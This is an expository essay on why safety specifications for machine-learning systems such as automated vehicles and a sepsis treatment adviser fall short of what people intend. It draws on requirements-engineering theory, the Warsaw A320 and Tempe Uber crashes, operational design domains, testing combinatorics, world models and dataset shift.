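# Why open environments, system interactions and delegated decisions make safety hard to specify for machine-learning systems

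## What a safety specification is and why it falls short of what people intend

A safety specification states explicitly what a system must and must not do, and under which assumptions, for its use to be acceptably safe. Engineers write one before they build a system and test the finished product against it. The results form part of the evidence in an assurance argument, a structured case, with stated assumptions, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. This works fairly well for a lift or a railway signal, because engineers can list most of the situations the machine will meet. Machine learning, in which a system's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, has extended automation to tasks where such a list has no obvious end, such as driving through a town or advising on the treatment of a critically ill patient. Safety engineers still disagree about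 whether anyone can make a convincing assurance argument for these tasks. The difficulty starts before any software exists, because what people write down falls short of what they want.

### Intended and specified functionality

Intended functionality is what people want from a system, including much that nobody has put into words. Specified functionality is what the written specification requires. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls the difference between them the semantic gap. Every complex project has such a gap, and engineers usually narrow it by reviewing requirements and running field trials. The paper is about systems where the gap stays wide.

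People intend an automated vehicle to give way to anyone who is crossing, or about to cross, at a pedestrian crossing without signals, and otherwise to keep moving. A specification might require the vehicle to stop whenever a pedestrian stands within one metre of the kerb. A vehicle that follows this rule will stop for a man reading his phone at a bus stop, but will drive on while a child runs towards the crossing from three metres away. An engineer can fix both cases by adding a term for walking speed and an exemption for bus stops, but the vehicle will probably meet another case on the next street that the specification gets wrong.

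The medical counterpart is the AI Clinician, a system that advises on the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. It reads the electronic patient record and recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A doctor decides whether to follow the advice. Doctors intend to cure the patient, but the developers could specify only the narrower goal of choosing actions with a high predicted probability of moving the patient into a higher-scoring state, out of the 750 states that the system distinguishes. Burton and colleagues locate the semantic gap in this translation from intention to specification. The system may recommend more fluid for a patient who a clinician can see already has too much fluid in the body, because the record may not show it.

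### Specification insufficiency and performance insufficiency

The main functional safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a software bug. Neither the vehicle at the bus stop nor the sepsis adviser has malfunctioned. A later standard, ISO 21448 on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning*, explain that in this standard's model, an insufficiency in the function stays latent until a triggering condition in the environment turns it into hazardous behaviour.

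A specification insufficiency is an omission or error in the specification that causes a hazard even if the system meets the specification perfectly. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an automated vehicle drives past a row of parked cars on an inner-city street as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The specification covers pedestrians and parked cars, but not occluded areas that might hold a pedestrian, so the vehicle keeps its lane at a speed from which it cannot stop in time. Better detection of visible people would not help, because this pedestrian is hidden. The specification has to include occlusion and require the vehicle to respond to road users it cannot yet see.

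A performance insufficiency is a limit in what the built system can do, so that it fails to meet a sound specification. The illustration in Burton and colleagues is an image classifier that gives an 83% probability to a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which a human could not tell from the last, it gives the same object 26%, and 67% to a road sign. The requirement to recognise pedestrians was perfectly good. (Neither example reports a measurement; both are there to fix the idea.)

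The distinction matters because the two faults need different repairs. More training images may steady the classifier, but they help with the parked cars only once somebody has noticed that hidden pedestrians matter. Tests are unlikely to reveal that omission, because engineers derive them from the same specification. Still, the two faults can be harder to separate than the definitions suggest. If the specification requires recognition of pedestrians but doesn't define how steady it must be from frame to frame, one could fairly call the flicker a specification insufficiency too. Burton and Herd make a similar point when they note that engineers may discover which properties to specify only during testing and operation.

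### The argument that a specification has to support

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, set out in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) what it takes for a specification to be adequate. Their scheme separates statements about the world from statements about the machine. A requirement, R, describes the world as people want it to be: no one on the crossing gets hurt. Domain assumptions, D, describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does: how long a car takes to stop on wet asphalt, how fast people walk. The specification, S, describes what the machine must do, and it may mention only things that the machine can sense or control. The specification is adequate if the requirement follows from the assumptions and the specification together:

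D, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means "entails". Because of the restriction on S, it cannot refer to a person's intention to cross, which no camera can detect. S can refer to a shape that moves towards the kerb at a certain speed, but D must then contain the claim that people who are about to cross look like that. If the claim is false, the machine can fully satisfy S while R fails.

Jackson illustrated the point with an accident. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two people died. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft on the ground and is dangerous in the air, so the software blocks it until the aircraft has landed. In Jackson's simplified version the pieces are these:

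- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- D1: the wheel sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- D2: the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: the software makes reverse thrust available if and only if pulses arrive.

The deduction is valid. Under S, reverse thrust is enabled exactly when wheel pulses arrive; under D1, pulses arrive exactly when the wheels are turning; and under D2, the wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Together these imply R. But on a wet runway the wheels can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without turning. The aircraft is then moving on the runway, but no pulses arrive, and the software withholds reverse thrust as S requires. D2 is false in this case, and no amount of checking the software against S could have exposed the error.

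The Polish investigators' report describes a more complicated mechanism than Jackson does. The aircraft came in fast. Its right main wheels touched down about 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, and the left ones nine seconds later, at about 1,525 metres. Reverse thrust and the spoilers, panels on the wing that help press the aircraft onto the ground, required the shock absorbers on both legs to be compressed, so the lack of weight on the left leg delayed them. The wheel brakes depended on how fast the wheels were turning, which delayed them about four seconds more. The investigators put the crew's decisions first among the causes and treated the braking logic as a contributing design feature. Jackson's version simplifies these events but is right about the logical fault. The designers had assumed that an aircraft on the runway would have weight on both legs and its wheels spinning, which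 was not true of this aircraft for several seconds.

In the terms of ISO 21448, a later standard, this was a specification insufficiency, with a wet runway and a one-sided touchdown as its triggering conditions. It arose even though the logic had no learned component and a runway is one of the most orderly environments in transport.

### Three sources of the gap

Burton and colleagues trace the semantic gap to three root causes: a complex and unpredictable environment, a complex and unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. Burton and Herd keep these causes but expand the second to include the system's interactions with other technical systems and with operators, users and bystanders. Neither paper connects the causes to Zave and Jackson's entailment, but each cause mainly complicates a different part of that entailment.

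An open environment makes the assumptions in D hard to complete and keep true. At Warsaw one or two assumptions were false, and engineers could correct them afterwards. A town street contains road users of every size, speed and ability, and Burton and colleagues consider it impossible to specify completely. They call such an environment an open context, one too varied and changeable for anyone to describe in full at design time. Assumptions that were true at first can also become false as new kinds of vehicle appear, or as a hospital meets new bacteria and adopts new treatments. Developers commonly respond by stating an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work, which shortens D but limits what the system can do.

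Interactions make D depend on S. The entailment treats the assumptions as facts that hold whatever the machine does, but at the crossing, the vehicle's behaviour changes what pedestrians do. A pedestrian who sees the vehicle slow down steps out, and one who has learned that automated vehicles always stop may step out without looking. Assumptions that engineers based on watching people among human drivers can become false because S is now in force. Complexity inside the system causes a similar problem. A vehicle merges camera, radar and other sensor data, predicts what others will do and picks a manoeuvre, and the behaviour of the whole may not follow from separate statements about the parts.

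Delegating decisions to a machine makes the requirement, R, harder to state. While a driver sits at the wheel, D includes a strong and usually unwritten assumption that a competent person will deal with whatever the machine does not. Without the driver, the specification, S, has to cover all of those situations, including what the vehicle should do when no completely safe option remains. Someone must state the requirement before that part of S can be written, and often nobody has. Driving instructors teach people to give way to someone who is "about to cross" without defining the phrase. In sepsis treatment, the requirement itself is in dispute because doctors disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors. Burton and Herd add that a system lacks the contextual understanding a person uses to fill such gaps, and that the transfer of decisions can also be seen as an expression of ambiguity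 already present in the task.

The three categories overlap. A bystander is part of the environment and also a party to an interaction, and a disagreement about R often appears as an argument about D. The division is still useful for finding which premise of a safety argument is weak.

### Why training on data does not remove the problem

When developers cannot write a rule that separates a person about to cross from a person waiting for a bus, they can train a network on many thousands of examples of each so that it learns the rule. This has worked very well for recognition tasks, but Burton and colleagues describe a "no free lunch" effect, in which the problem of deriving a specification becomes the problem of demonstrating that the learned behaviour meets the intention. That demonstration requires a statement of the intention precise enough to check behaviour against, which is the specification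 that developers lacked in the first place.

Part of the specification is in the selected datasets, which Burton and Herd describe as an implicit specification. Whoever chooses which streets to film, at what hours, and what the label "pedestrian" means is deciding what the system must handle, usually without writing the decision down. If the images contain no labelled occlusions, the data repeats the omission from the parked-car example. The omission is harder to notice in the data because a reviewer can't check a million images the way they can read a page of requirements.

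Burton and Herd also give the task a formal shape. Let M be the trained model, A the assumptions about its inputs and G the guarantees that its outputs must fulfil. The safety contract is that for every input i

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Any realistic model will sometimes break the specification, so the practical requirement is that the probability of G given A, over the inputs that occur in operation, meets an acceptance criterion set in advance. For a task like driving, nobody knows the distribution of those inputs exactly. Engineers therefore estimate the failure rate from a finite sample, in the simplest version treating all inputs as equally likely, and how far the estimate differs from the failure rate on the road remains uncertain.

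This contract is narrower than Zave and Jackson's entailment because it covers only whether the model does what G requires. Training does not directly affect whether G, together with the facts about the world, is enough to keep people on the crossing unhurt. For example, a model can reach 99.99% on a guarantee that leaves out hidden pedestrians.

The sepsis adviser shows how the gap can affect the evaluation too. The direct test would be to follow the system's recommendations and compare patients with a control group, but this is ethically difficult when doctors think a recommendation is unwise. Researchers have therefore used past records to compare the system's recommendations with what clinicians did, modelling each clinician as someone who decides only on the patient's current recorded state. Burton and colleagues object that real clinicians also use the patient's history and a physical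 examination. The comparison omits the same information as the system, so a good score doesn't show that the system is safe for the patient with fluid overload.

How much of the specification problem remains after training depends on the task. When people agree at a glance whether a picture contains a person, labels capture what they intend fairly well, and the remaining problem is mostly how well the model performs. There is no such agreement on the right dose of a vasopressor for labels to capture.

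### Which source dominates in a given system

Someone who has to judge a specification would like to know where to look first. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, offer a classification that helps, though they built it for a broader purpose. (All six authors of *Mind the Gaps* are among them.) It rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions and draws the result as a radar chart. The authors do not sort the dimensions by the three sources. The right-hand column of this table does so:

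| Dimension | What level 5 means | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Developers give mostly high-level objectives | Specification left to training |
| Adaptiveness | The system adapts to foreseen changes, reacts to unforeseen ones and learns from them | Interactions and system complexity |
| Breadth of functionality | Many types of task or output | Interactions and system complexity |
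| Depth of functionality | Many very complex sub-tasks | Interactions and system complexity |
| Environmental diversity | No bound on types of element or their interactions | Open environment; interactions |
| Environmental dynamism | At least two of frequency, speed and size of change are high | Open environment |
| Independence from intervention | No human intervention in any intended context | Delegated decisions |
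| Independence from oversight | People audit only after accidents and incidents | Delegated decisions |

On a rough reading of the level descriptions, a driverless vehicle at the crossing scores 4 or 5 on both environmental dimensions and on independence from intervention. The open environment and the delegated decisions should be examined first, followed closely by the interactions. The sepsis adviser scores low on independence, because a doctor sees every recommendation and can reject it. Its highest score is probably for underspecification, since it learned its policy from records of past treatment.

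That low profile for the sepsis adviser is misleading in two ways. First, Porter and colleagues rate only the environment that a system can perceive, so a system that receives just 48 recorded variables appears to have a simple environment, even though the danger lies in what the record leaves out. Second, they rate a system as its developers intend it to operate. Burton and colleagues warn that busy clinicians may come to accept the recommendations without question. The system would then be advisory in name only, and clinicians would be delegating much larger decisions to it than the chart shows. A user of the framework would do well to rate the system a second time, based on how people actually use it and including the parts of the environment it cannot perceive.

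The underspecification dimension measures how far developers have replaced step-by-step rules with learning, not the size of the semantic gap. The braking logic at Warsaw had a semantic gap, but it would sit at level 0 because every rule was encoded. Sixteen practitioners and researchers tried the framework, and fifteen saw a use for it in their own work. That is encouraging about usability, but it doesn't show whether a given profile predicts a given kind of hazard.

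### Whether AI or the open context is to blame

Much of the literature treats machine learning as the cause of the disruption to established safety practice. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the V-shaped development process in which each level of design has a matching level of tests. Nolte and colleagues, a group from the Technical University of Braunschweig and several German companies, think this view identifies the wrong cause, or at least only one of two. The root cause, in their view, is uncertainty about the open context, which would be a problem even for an automated vehicle with no learned component. Their parked-car example is meant to show this. The risk comes from an incomplete description of the environment, and engineers can find it before they choose an implementation. The group counts fewer problems as specific to AI: models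 too complex for an engineer to follow, outputs that jump after tiny changes in the input, and properties of datasets such as labels and coverage.

A recent review of automated driving, *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) by Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, similarly separates the two, and one of its examples supports the point about context. A vehicle perceives much the same free space ahead of it on two roads. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, where the space is drivable. The other has a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, just after lessons have ended, and children may come out from between parked cars. Whether the space is drivable also depends on whether it is a weekday or a holiday. This difficulty does not come from neural networks. But Ullrich and colleagues argue that rule-based "if this, then that" structures cannot cope with such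 variety and that AI is a promising way to improve on them. If they are right, developers use learning because the context is open, and the two difficulties that Nolte and colleagues separate will mostly occur together in practice.

Nolte and colleagues seem right about where specification insufficiencies come from. The Warsaw case is better evidence for their view than their own hypothetical street, since it involved real software, no learning and a false assumption about the world. Their position is weaker on how engineers find such insufficiencies. The Warsaw investigators could read the braking logic, see which conditions it required and name the assumption behind each one. In a trained network, the corresponding assumption may not be written down anywhere, and an engineer has to infer it from the data and from how the system fails. Nolte and colleagues also restrict their argument to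 systems that stop learning before deployment, and set aside those that keep learning in service as a further category of challenges.

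## Describing an operating environment that cannot be listed in full

*The Safety of Autonomy* gives the example of a person driving from York to London, who fills in countless details without noticing that the task left them unspecified. When a machine drives instead, its developers have to supply those details. Many concern the road, the weather and the people nearby, so they belong among the domain assumptions, the D in Zave and Jackson's entailment. The first practical task is to write down D, but nobody can list all of it in an open context.

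### Drawing the boundary

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for describing an operating environment that cannot be listed in full. The procedure is the first of eight stages in building an assurance argument. The University of York first issued the guidance in 2022 and revised it in July 2026.

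Engineers start with the autonomous capability, meaning what the system will do by itself and what it will leave to people. For example, an office robot that delivers small packages may rely on staff to load and unload them. The engineers then define the operational design domain (ODD). Under ISO 34501, a vocabulary standard for testing automated vehicles, its limits can concern place, weather, time of day and traffic. Hawkins and colleagues, whose guidance also covers drones, ships and medical systems, call it the operational domain model. Next, the engineers derive the scenarios the system may meet within the ODD. They validate both the ODD and the scenarios, and write an argument that the two together are complete and correct enough to support a claim of safe operation.

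For the vehicle at the pedestrian crossing, a first ODD might cover streets in one named town with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in dry weather or rain up to a stated intensity but not in snow, with cars, cyclists and pedestrians present. If trials show that the vehicle cannot see far enough in heavy rain, the engineers can lower the rain limit or change the sensors. Hawkins and colleagues expect several rounds of these revisions, because the vehicle's capabilities and the limits of the ODD have to match.

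The way an ODD treats things it doesn't mention affects safety. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) distinguishes a restrictive definition, which admits only what it lists, from a permissive one, which admits everything except what it excludes. If a town's ODD never mentions horses, a mounted police officer is outside it under the restrictive definition and inside it under the permissive one. Skoglund and colleagues adopt the restrictive definition, which seems safer but protects the officer only if the vehicle can tell that it has met something not on the list. The definition also restricts only the attributes that somebody thought of. If the list has no entry for low sun, every degree of glare is inside the ODD by default.

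Many AI systems have had no defined operating envelope. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that this made the risks of general-purpose models intractable to evaluate, because the models have so many possible applications. She proposed writing operational design domains for them too. An assessor can examine an AI agent that issues refunds for one shop, through one database and up to a fixed sum, but has very little to start from when the same model is offered for "office work".

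### Listed and unlisted scenarios

A scene is a snapshot, such as a robot and a member of staff in an office corridor. A scenario adds time, such as the two approaching the same right-angled corner from opposite directions. Hawkins and colleagues use a diagram to show how the ODD limits the set of scenarios. A large area stands for everything that could happen in the real world, and a smaller one for the scenarios that people know about. The ODD boundary encloses part of this space, which reduces what the engineers have to deal with. Inside the boundary, green marks the scenarios they have identified and red marks those they have missed. The red scenarios matter most for safety, because nobody has assessed or mitigated them. Hawkins and colleagues accept that the red area will never disappear for a setting such as an urban street, so the aim is to make it as small as possible.

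An ODD also doesn't specify what the vehicle must do inside it. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, derive scenarios by combining the conditions in the ODD with a catalogue of 21 behaviours for motorways, towns and freight hubs. A behaviour such as changing lane becomes testable once it has conditions and a criterion, such as rain, a speed of 105 km/h and a gap of two seconds. They organise the conditions in six layers, taken from the PEGASUS research project: road geometry, road furniture and traffic rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. An engineer working through these layers for "give way at a crossing" can add a bend just before the crossing, worn markings, roadworks that push pedestrians into the carriageway, a child on a scooter and low sun. This is a good way to cover scenarios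 inside the ODD, but it can only combine conditions and behaviours that are already listed.

For validation, Hawkins and colleagues recommend review by a range of experienced people, with simulations so that everyone pictures the same events, and a comparison with field data to see whether systems in operation have met anything missing from the list. Reviewers from one company may share its assumptions, and field data contain only what has already happened on the roads where somebody collected them. (Estimating how much remains unlisted is a separate statistical problem.)

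### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a vehicle testing Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was about 110 metres from the nearest marked crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, includes a timeline of the software's outputs.

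The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the vehicle was travelling at about 70 km/h. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then several times as one or the other, and from 2.6 seconds before the impact mostly as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept treating her as stationary or as travelling along the neighbouring lane, although she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. A one-second delay, which Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms, then used up most of the remaining time.

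The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The investigators found that its design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a marked crossing. The sensors had detected her in good time, and nothing in the computer had broken. (The Board put the human operator's inattention first among the causes.) In Zave and Jackson's terms, D contained the assumption that people on foot cross at crossings. A paved path across the central reservation near the crash site was evidence against this assumption, as were the signs there telling pedestrians to use the crossing, presumably put up because people were not doing so.

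This scenario was in the red area, but any resident of Tempe could have listed it. Discussions of open contexts tend to focus on freak events, but the crash shows that a list can also omit something ordinary. Once the assumption was identified, engineers could correct it. Uber told the investigators that its revised software, when run on the recorded sensor data, would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

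### Choosing the level of detail

An ODD can list an object but omit the attribute that makes it dangerous. An ODD for an office robot that lists only "doors" overlooks translucent ones, which lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may fail to detect. Hawkins and colleagues advise specifying the material. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they advise separate entries for adults and children, because a single entry for "people" would omit differences that affect safety. The Tempe case suggests also specifying where pedestrians are relative to a crossing. In Ullrich and colleagues' example of a street with a school bus, the relevant attribute is whether lessons have just ended, which few engineers would think of as a property of a road.

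Adding attributes or values quickly increases the number of combinations. An environment with ten attributes and four possible values for each has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. With five values each, the number is 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. If a simulation takes one minute, a single computer needs about two years for the smaller set and more than eighteen for the larger. A company with enough computers could simulate every combination, but it could not run them all on a test track. The combinations are also static, so two scenarios can share all ten values and still differ, for example if a child steps out half a second later in one of them.

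Pairwise coverage is a common compromise. The tester chooses a small set of tests in which every value of each attribute occurs at least once with every value of each other attribute. Ten attributes with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 combinations to cover. A single test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives this practice some empirical support. In failure reports from four kinds of conventional software, one condition or a combination of two accounted for between 70% and 97% of the failures.

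Pairwise testing leaves most of the larger combinations untested. Ten attributes form 120 triples with 64 combinations each, for a total of 7,680. Thirty tests can cover at most 30 × 120 = 3,600 of these, less than half. If a vehicle fails only when a pedestrian is pushing a bicycle, in the dark, on a wet road, a pairwise set may well not include that case. It is doubtful that the figures from conventional software carry over to a neural network, whose output can depend on thousands of pixels together. Pairwise testing also cannot cover a value that is missing from the table. If Uber's engineers had listed "away from a crossing" as a position for pedestrians, even a set that used every value just once would have tested it.

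The results can also give a misleading failure rate if the tests do not reflect how often each condition occurs in operation. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both have worked correctly, but in Germany, where there are roughly four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. A pairwise set has the same defect, because it includes snow about as often as sunshine. Wiesbrock concludes that tests of learned components must match the frequencies in the ODD. This is good advice for estimating a failure rate, but less clearly so for finding unknown faults, because a representative sample consists mostly of uneventful driving and will contain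 few of the situations that kill people.

### Four ways to describe a slippery road

The descriptions so far have been lists. Engineers have richer forms available, and a wet road shows the differences between them. On a level road, with brakes strong enough to use all the grip the tyres have, a car that brakes from speed v needs a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. From 50 km/h the car needs about 12 metres at μ = 0.8, a typical dry road. At μ = 0.4, a slippery wet one, it needs about 25 metres, and at μ = 0.1, on ice, about 98. The time before the brakes act comes on top.

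An attribute list gives permitted values, such as a maximum hourly rainfall or a speed of up to 50 km/h. ISO 34503 supplies a standard hierarchy of such attributes for driving, and ASAM OpenODD is an industry project for a common format. Skoglund and colleagues note that the existing standards rely mostly on natural language, and they encode the ISO hierarchy in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple, so that a computer can check it. Their version can enforce ranges and simple conditions, such as a lane wider than 2.6 metres wherever trucks are present. Such a list is easy to review, but it uses a limit on rain in place of a limit on friction and doesn't state how the two are related. A road can stay slippery after the rain has stopped and every attribute is back within its range.

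An ontology adds kinds of things and logical relations between them. Engineers can use it to state that a bridge is part of a road, that black ice is a surface condition and that black ice cannot occur at 20 °C. This removes impossible combinations from the test set and helps engineers notice missing categories. However, an ontology cannot represent tendencies. Wiesbrock's example is that summer is warmer than winter, which is true in general but false on some days. Another tendency is that bridges freeze before the road on either side.

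A probabilistic network, usually a Bayesian network, can represent such tendencies. It links each variable to those it depends on and gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of theirs. An engineer can then find how likely μ is to be below 0.4 on a rainy November evening. But the tables of probabilities can be very large. If friction has four levels and depends on five variables with four values each, its table alone has 4⁵ = 1,024 rows with three independent numbers in each, 3,072 in total, and nobody has measured most of them. Wiesbrock asks engineers only for the overall frequency of each value and for simple functions that describe the dependencies, and an algorithm then completes the network. He demonstrates this on a model of a railway line for automatic trains. The method makes large models manageable, but the individual frequencies don't determine how often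 values occur together. How often frost and a steep gradient coincide, for example, depends on the engineers' functions and on how the algorithm fills in the missing probabilities.

Even an accurate table of frequencies can mislead about what happens after a change. Suppose that human drivers brake from 50 km/h on dry roads and from 35 km/h on wet ones. If the friction coefficient μ is 0.8 in the dry and 0.4 in the wet, they need about 12 metres to stop in either case. A model trained on their records without speed as a variable would show that rain has no effect on braking distance. An automated vehicle that keeps to 50 km/h in the rain would then need twice the distance that the model predicts. Adding speed to the model fixes this error, but knowing to add it requires an understanding of what causes braking distance to change.

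Structural causal models express that knowledge as equations. Rain and drainage determine the film of water; the water, the tyre and the road surface determine μ; and μ and the speed determine the distance. An engineer can set one variable, say by doubling the rain while holding the speed fixed, and calculate the consequences. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes combining such equations with logical constraints and probabilities in a single model that a machine can check. The model would cover the environment, the system's internal state and the conditions for safe operation, so that engineers could trace a hazard back to an assumption and forward to a requirement. The paper presents this as a way to close the semantic gap.

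The proposal is attractive for the wet road because people know the physics and a reviewer can dispute each equation separately. Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with driving examples, which are much narrower than a model of a town. Someone still has to decide which causal arrows to draw, and data often cannot settle the matter. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) connects such models to research on identifiability, which asks when data can reveal a model's components. Often the components can be identified only "up to an equivalence", meaning that several causal structures fit the same observations but may predict different results when somebody intervenes.

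### Whether a formal world model can be faithful enough

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious use of such models, in proofs. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system affects the world, a safety specification that describes the acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The British research funder ARIA has supported similar work through Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up.

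A proof covers every case that the world model allows, including cases nobody has tested. The model does not have to be exact. For example, engineers may not know the friction coefficient μ on a given street, but if they can defend the claim that μ is never below 0.4, they only need to prove that the car stops in time for every μ of at least 0.4. The lower bound is then an explicit assumption that anyone who doubts the conclusion can challenge.

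Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replied that proofs are about symbols and will not give strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Even a single brake gives some support to his view. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats the friction between pad and disc as a primary source of uncertainty, since it varies substantially with the material, the temperature, contamination and how far the brake has been run in. Stopping distance depends on both this friction and the road's μ. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) surveys the safety evidence for several domains and concludes that claims made under one set of contact conditions, time margins or participants do not transfer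 unchanged to another.

The natural response is to widen the bounds, but this restricts what the system can do. If the engineers cannot rule out ice and must assume μ = 0.1 everywhere, a car that has to stop within the same 25 metres may drive at only 25 km/h, half its former speed. A bus company would find that limit hard to accept, but it is at least visible, and better measurements can relax it. A mechanism missing from the model is a worse problem, because widening the range of a parameter does not add the mechanism. The Warsaw deduction was valid despite such an omission. A proof about Mill Avenue that assumed pedestrians use crossings would also have been valid, but wider bounds on its parameters would not have accounted for a pedestrian who crossed elsewhere.

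Developers could try to avoid such omissions by training the world model on large amounts of video and sensor data, which contain many things engineers would not think to write down. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) credits learned world models with remarkable progress in prediction, but points out that they often leave out operating assumptions, causal dependencies and limits of validity. Developers thus have to choose between a written model that people can inspect and a learned one that captures more but is harder to check. Dickson's objection seems decisive against a complete formal model of a town, but it is much weaker against a formal model of braking, which involves few quantities, all with measurable bounds. How far formal modelling can extend from problems like braking towards problems like modelling a town is an open question, and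 behaviour that depends on other people's decisions looks like the hardest part.

### When the environment changes after release

A description of the operating environment can be accurate at release and wrong a year later. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes one form of this, covariate shift, in which the probability of the inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of the right answer given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a vision model trained on daytime images may be used at night, when pedestrians look different. The cause can be the weather, a biased sample of training data or the machine itself, such as a worn camera mounting that starts to vibrate.

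Sometimes p(y|x) changes as well, so the same input calls for a different answer. For example, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis warning model in April 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, because of spurious alerts. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and many now had fevers caused by a virus, whereas a fever had often pointed to a bacterial infection before. Nobody had altered the software, and the patients were still adults in the wards for which the hospital had bought it.

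Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, measured the effect on a larger scale. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% as the pandemic arrived, while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by about a third. The remaining patients were probably sicker and some of the extra alerts will have been right, so the rise does not prove that the model had become less accurate. But it shows how quickly the load on staff can change when no attribute in a plausible ODD, such as "adult inpatients", has changed. To cover this danger, an ODD would have had to include the mix of infections in circulation, which few developers had a reason to consider before 2020.

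Hawkins and colleagues limit the York procedure to activities before deployment, although engineers carrying them out should have later operation in mind. At design time, engineers can record, next to each assumption in D, what would show that it has stopped being true. For the sepsis model, this could have been the number of alerts per hundred patients, which a hospital can count every day without knowing which alerts are correct.

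### Recognising the edge of the ODD

A system that is safe only inside its ODD has to detect when it leaves. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot whose ODD includes rain but not snow. On a cold day, heavy rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot never gets a clear sign that it has left its ODD. The definition is at fault because it uses two everyday words, "rain" and "snow", to divide a continuous change.

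Even a precise definition may refer to something the system cannot sense, so engineers use a proxy. If a car's ODD sets a maximum rain intensity, the car can use its windscreen-wiper sensor and treat the switch to rapid wiping as the limit. Hawkins and colleagues consider this acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the ODD's maximum, which leaves a safety margin. They suggest similar margins elsewhere. For example, a drone that may fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h might apply the simpler rule of winds below 12 km/h, although it will then stay on the ground on some days when it could have flown safely. Engineers also have to stop the system from switching rapidly between "inside" and "outside" the ODD, for example by counting it as outside for a minimum time after each crossing.

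Hawkins and colleagues turn this into twelve checks for each boundary, one for each combination of four cases and three kinds of error. The system may be approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside or re-entering. For each case, engineers ask whether the system could recognise the boundary too early or too late, recognise it wrongly or not at all, or keep its result for too long or too short a time. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so engineers may also need analysis and simulation.

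Out-of-distribution detectors raise an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. They are useful because they need no list of the things that could go wrong, but an input can be unfamiliar to the model and still be inside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues show this with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, yet the model may never have learned it. The model can also miss a third sign, inside the ODD, because of how the developers tuned the training. An alarm alone therefore does not show whether the vehicle has left the conditions covered by its safety claim or has met a gap in the model's training within those conditions.

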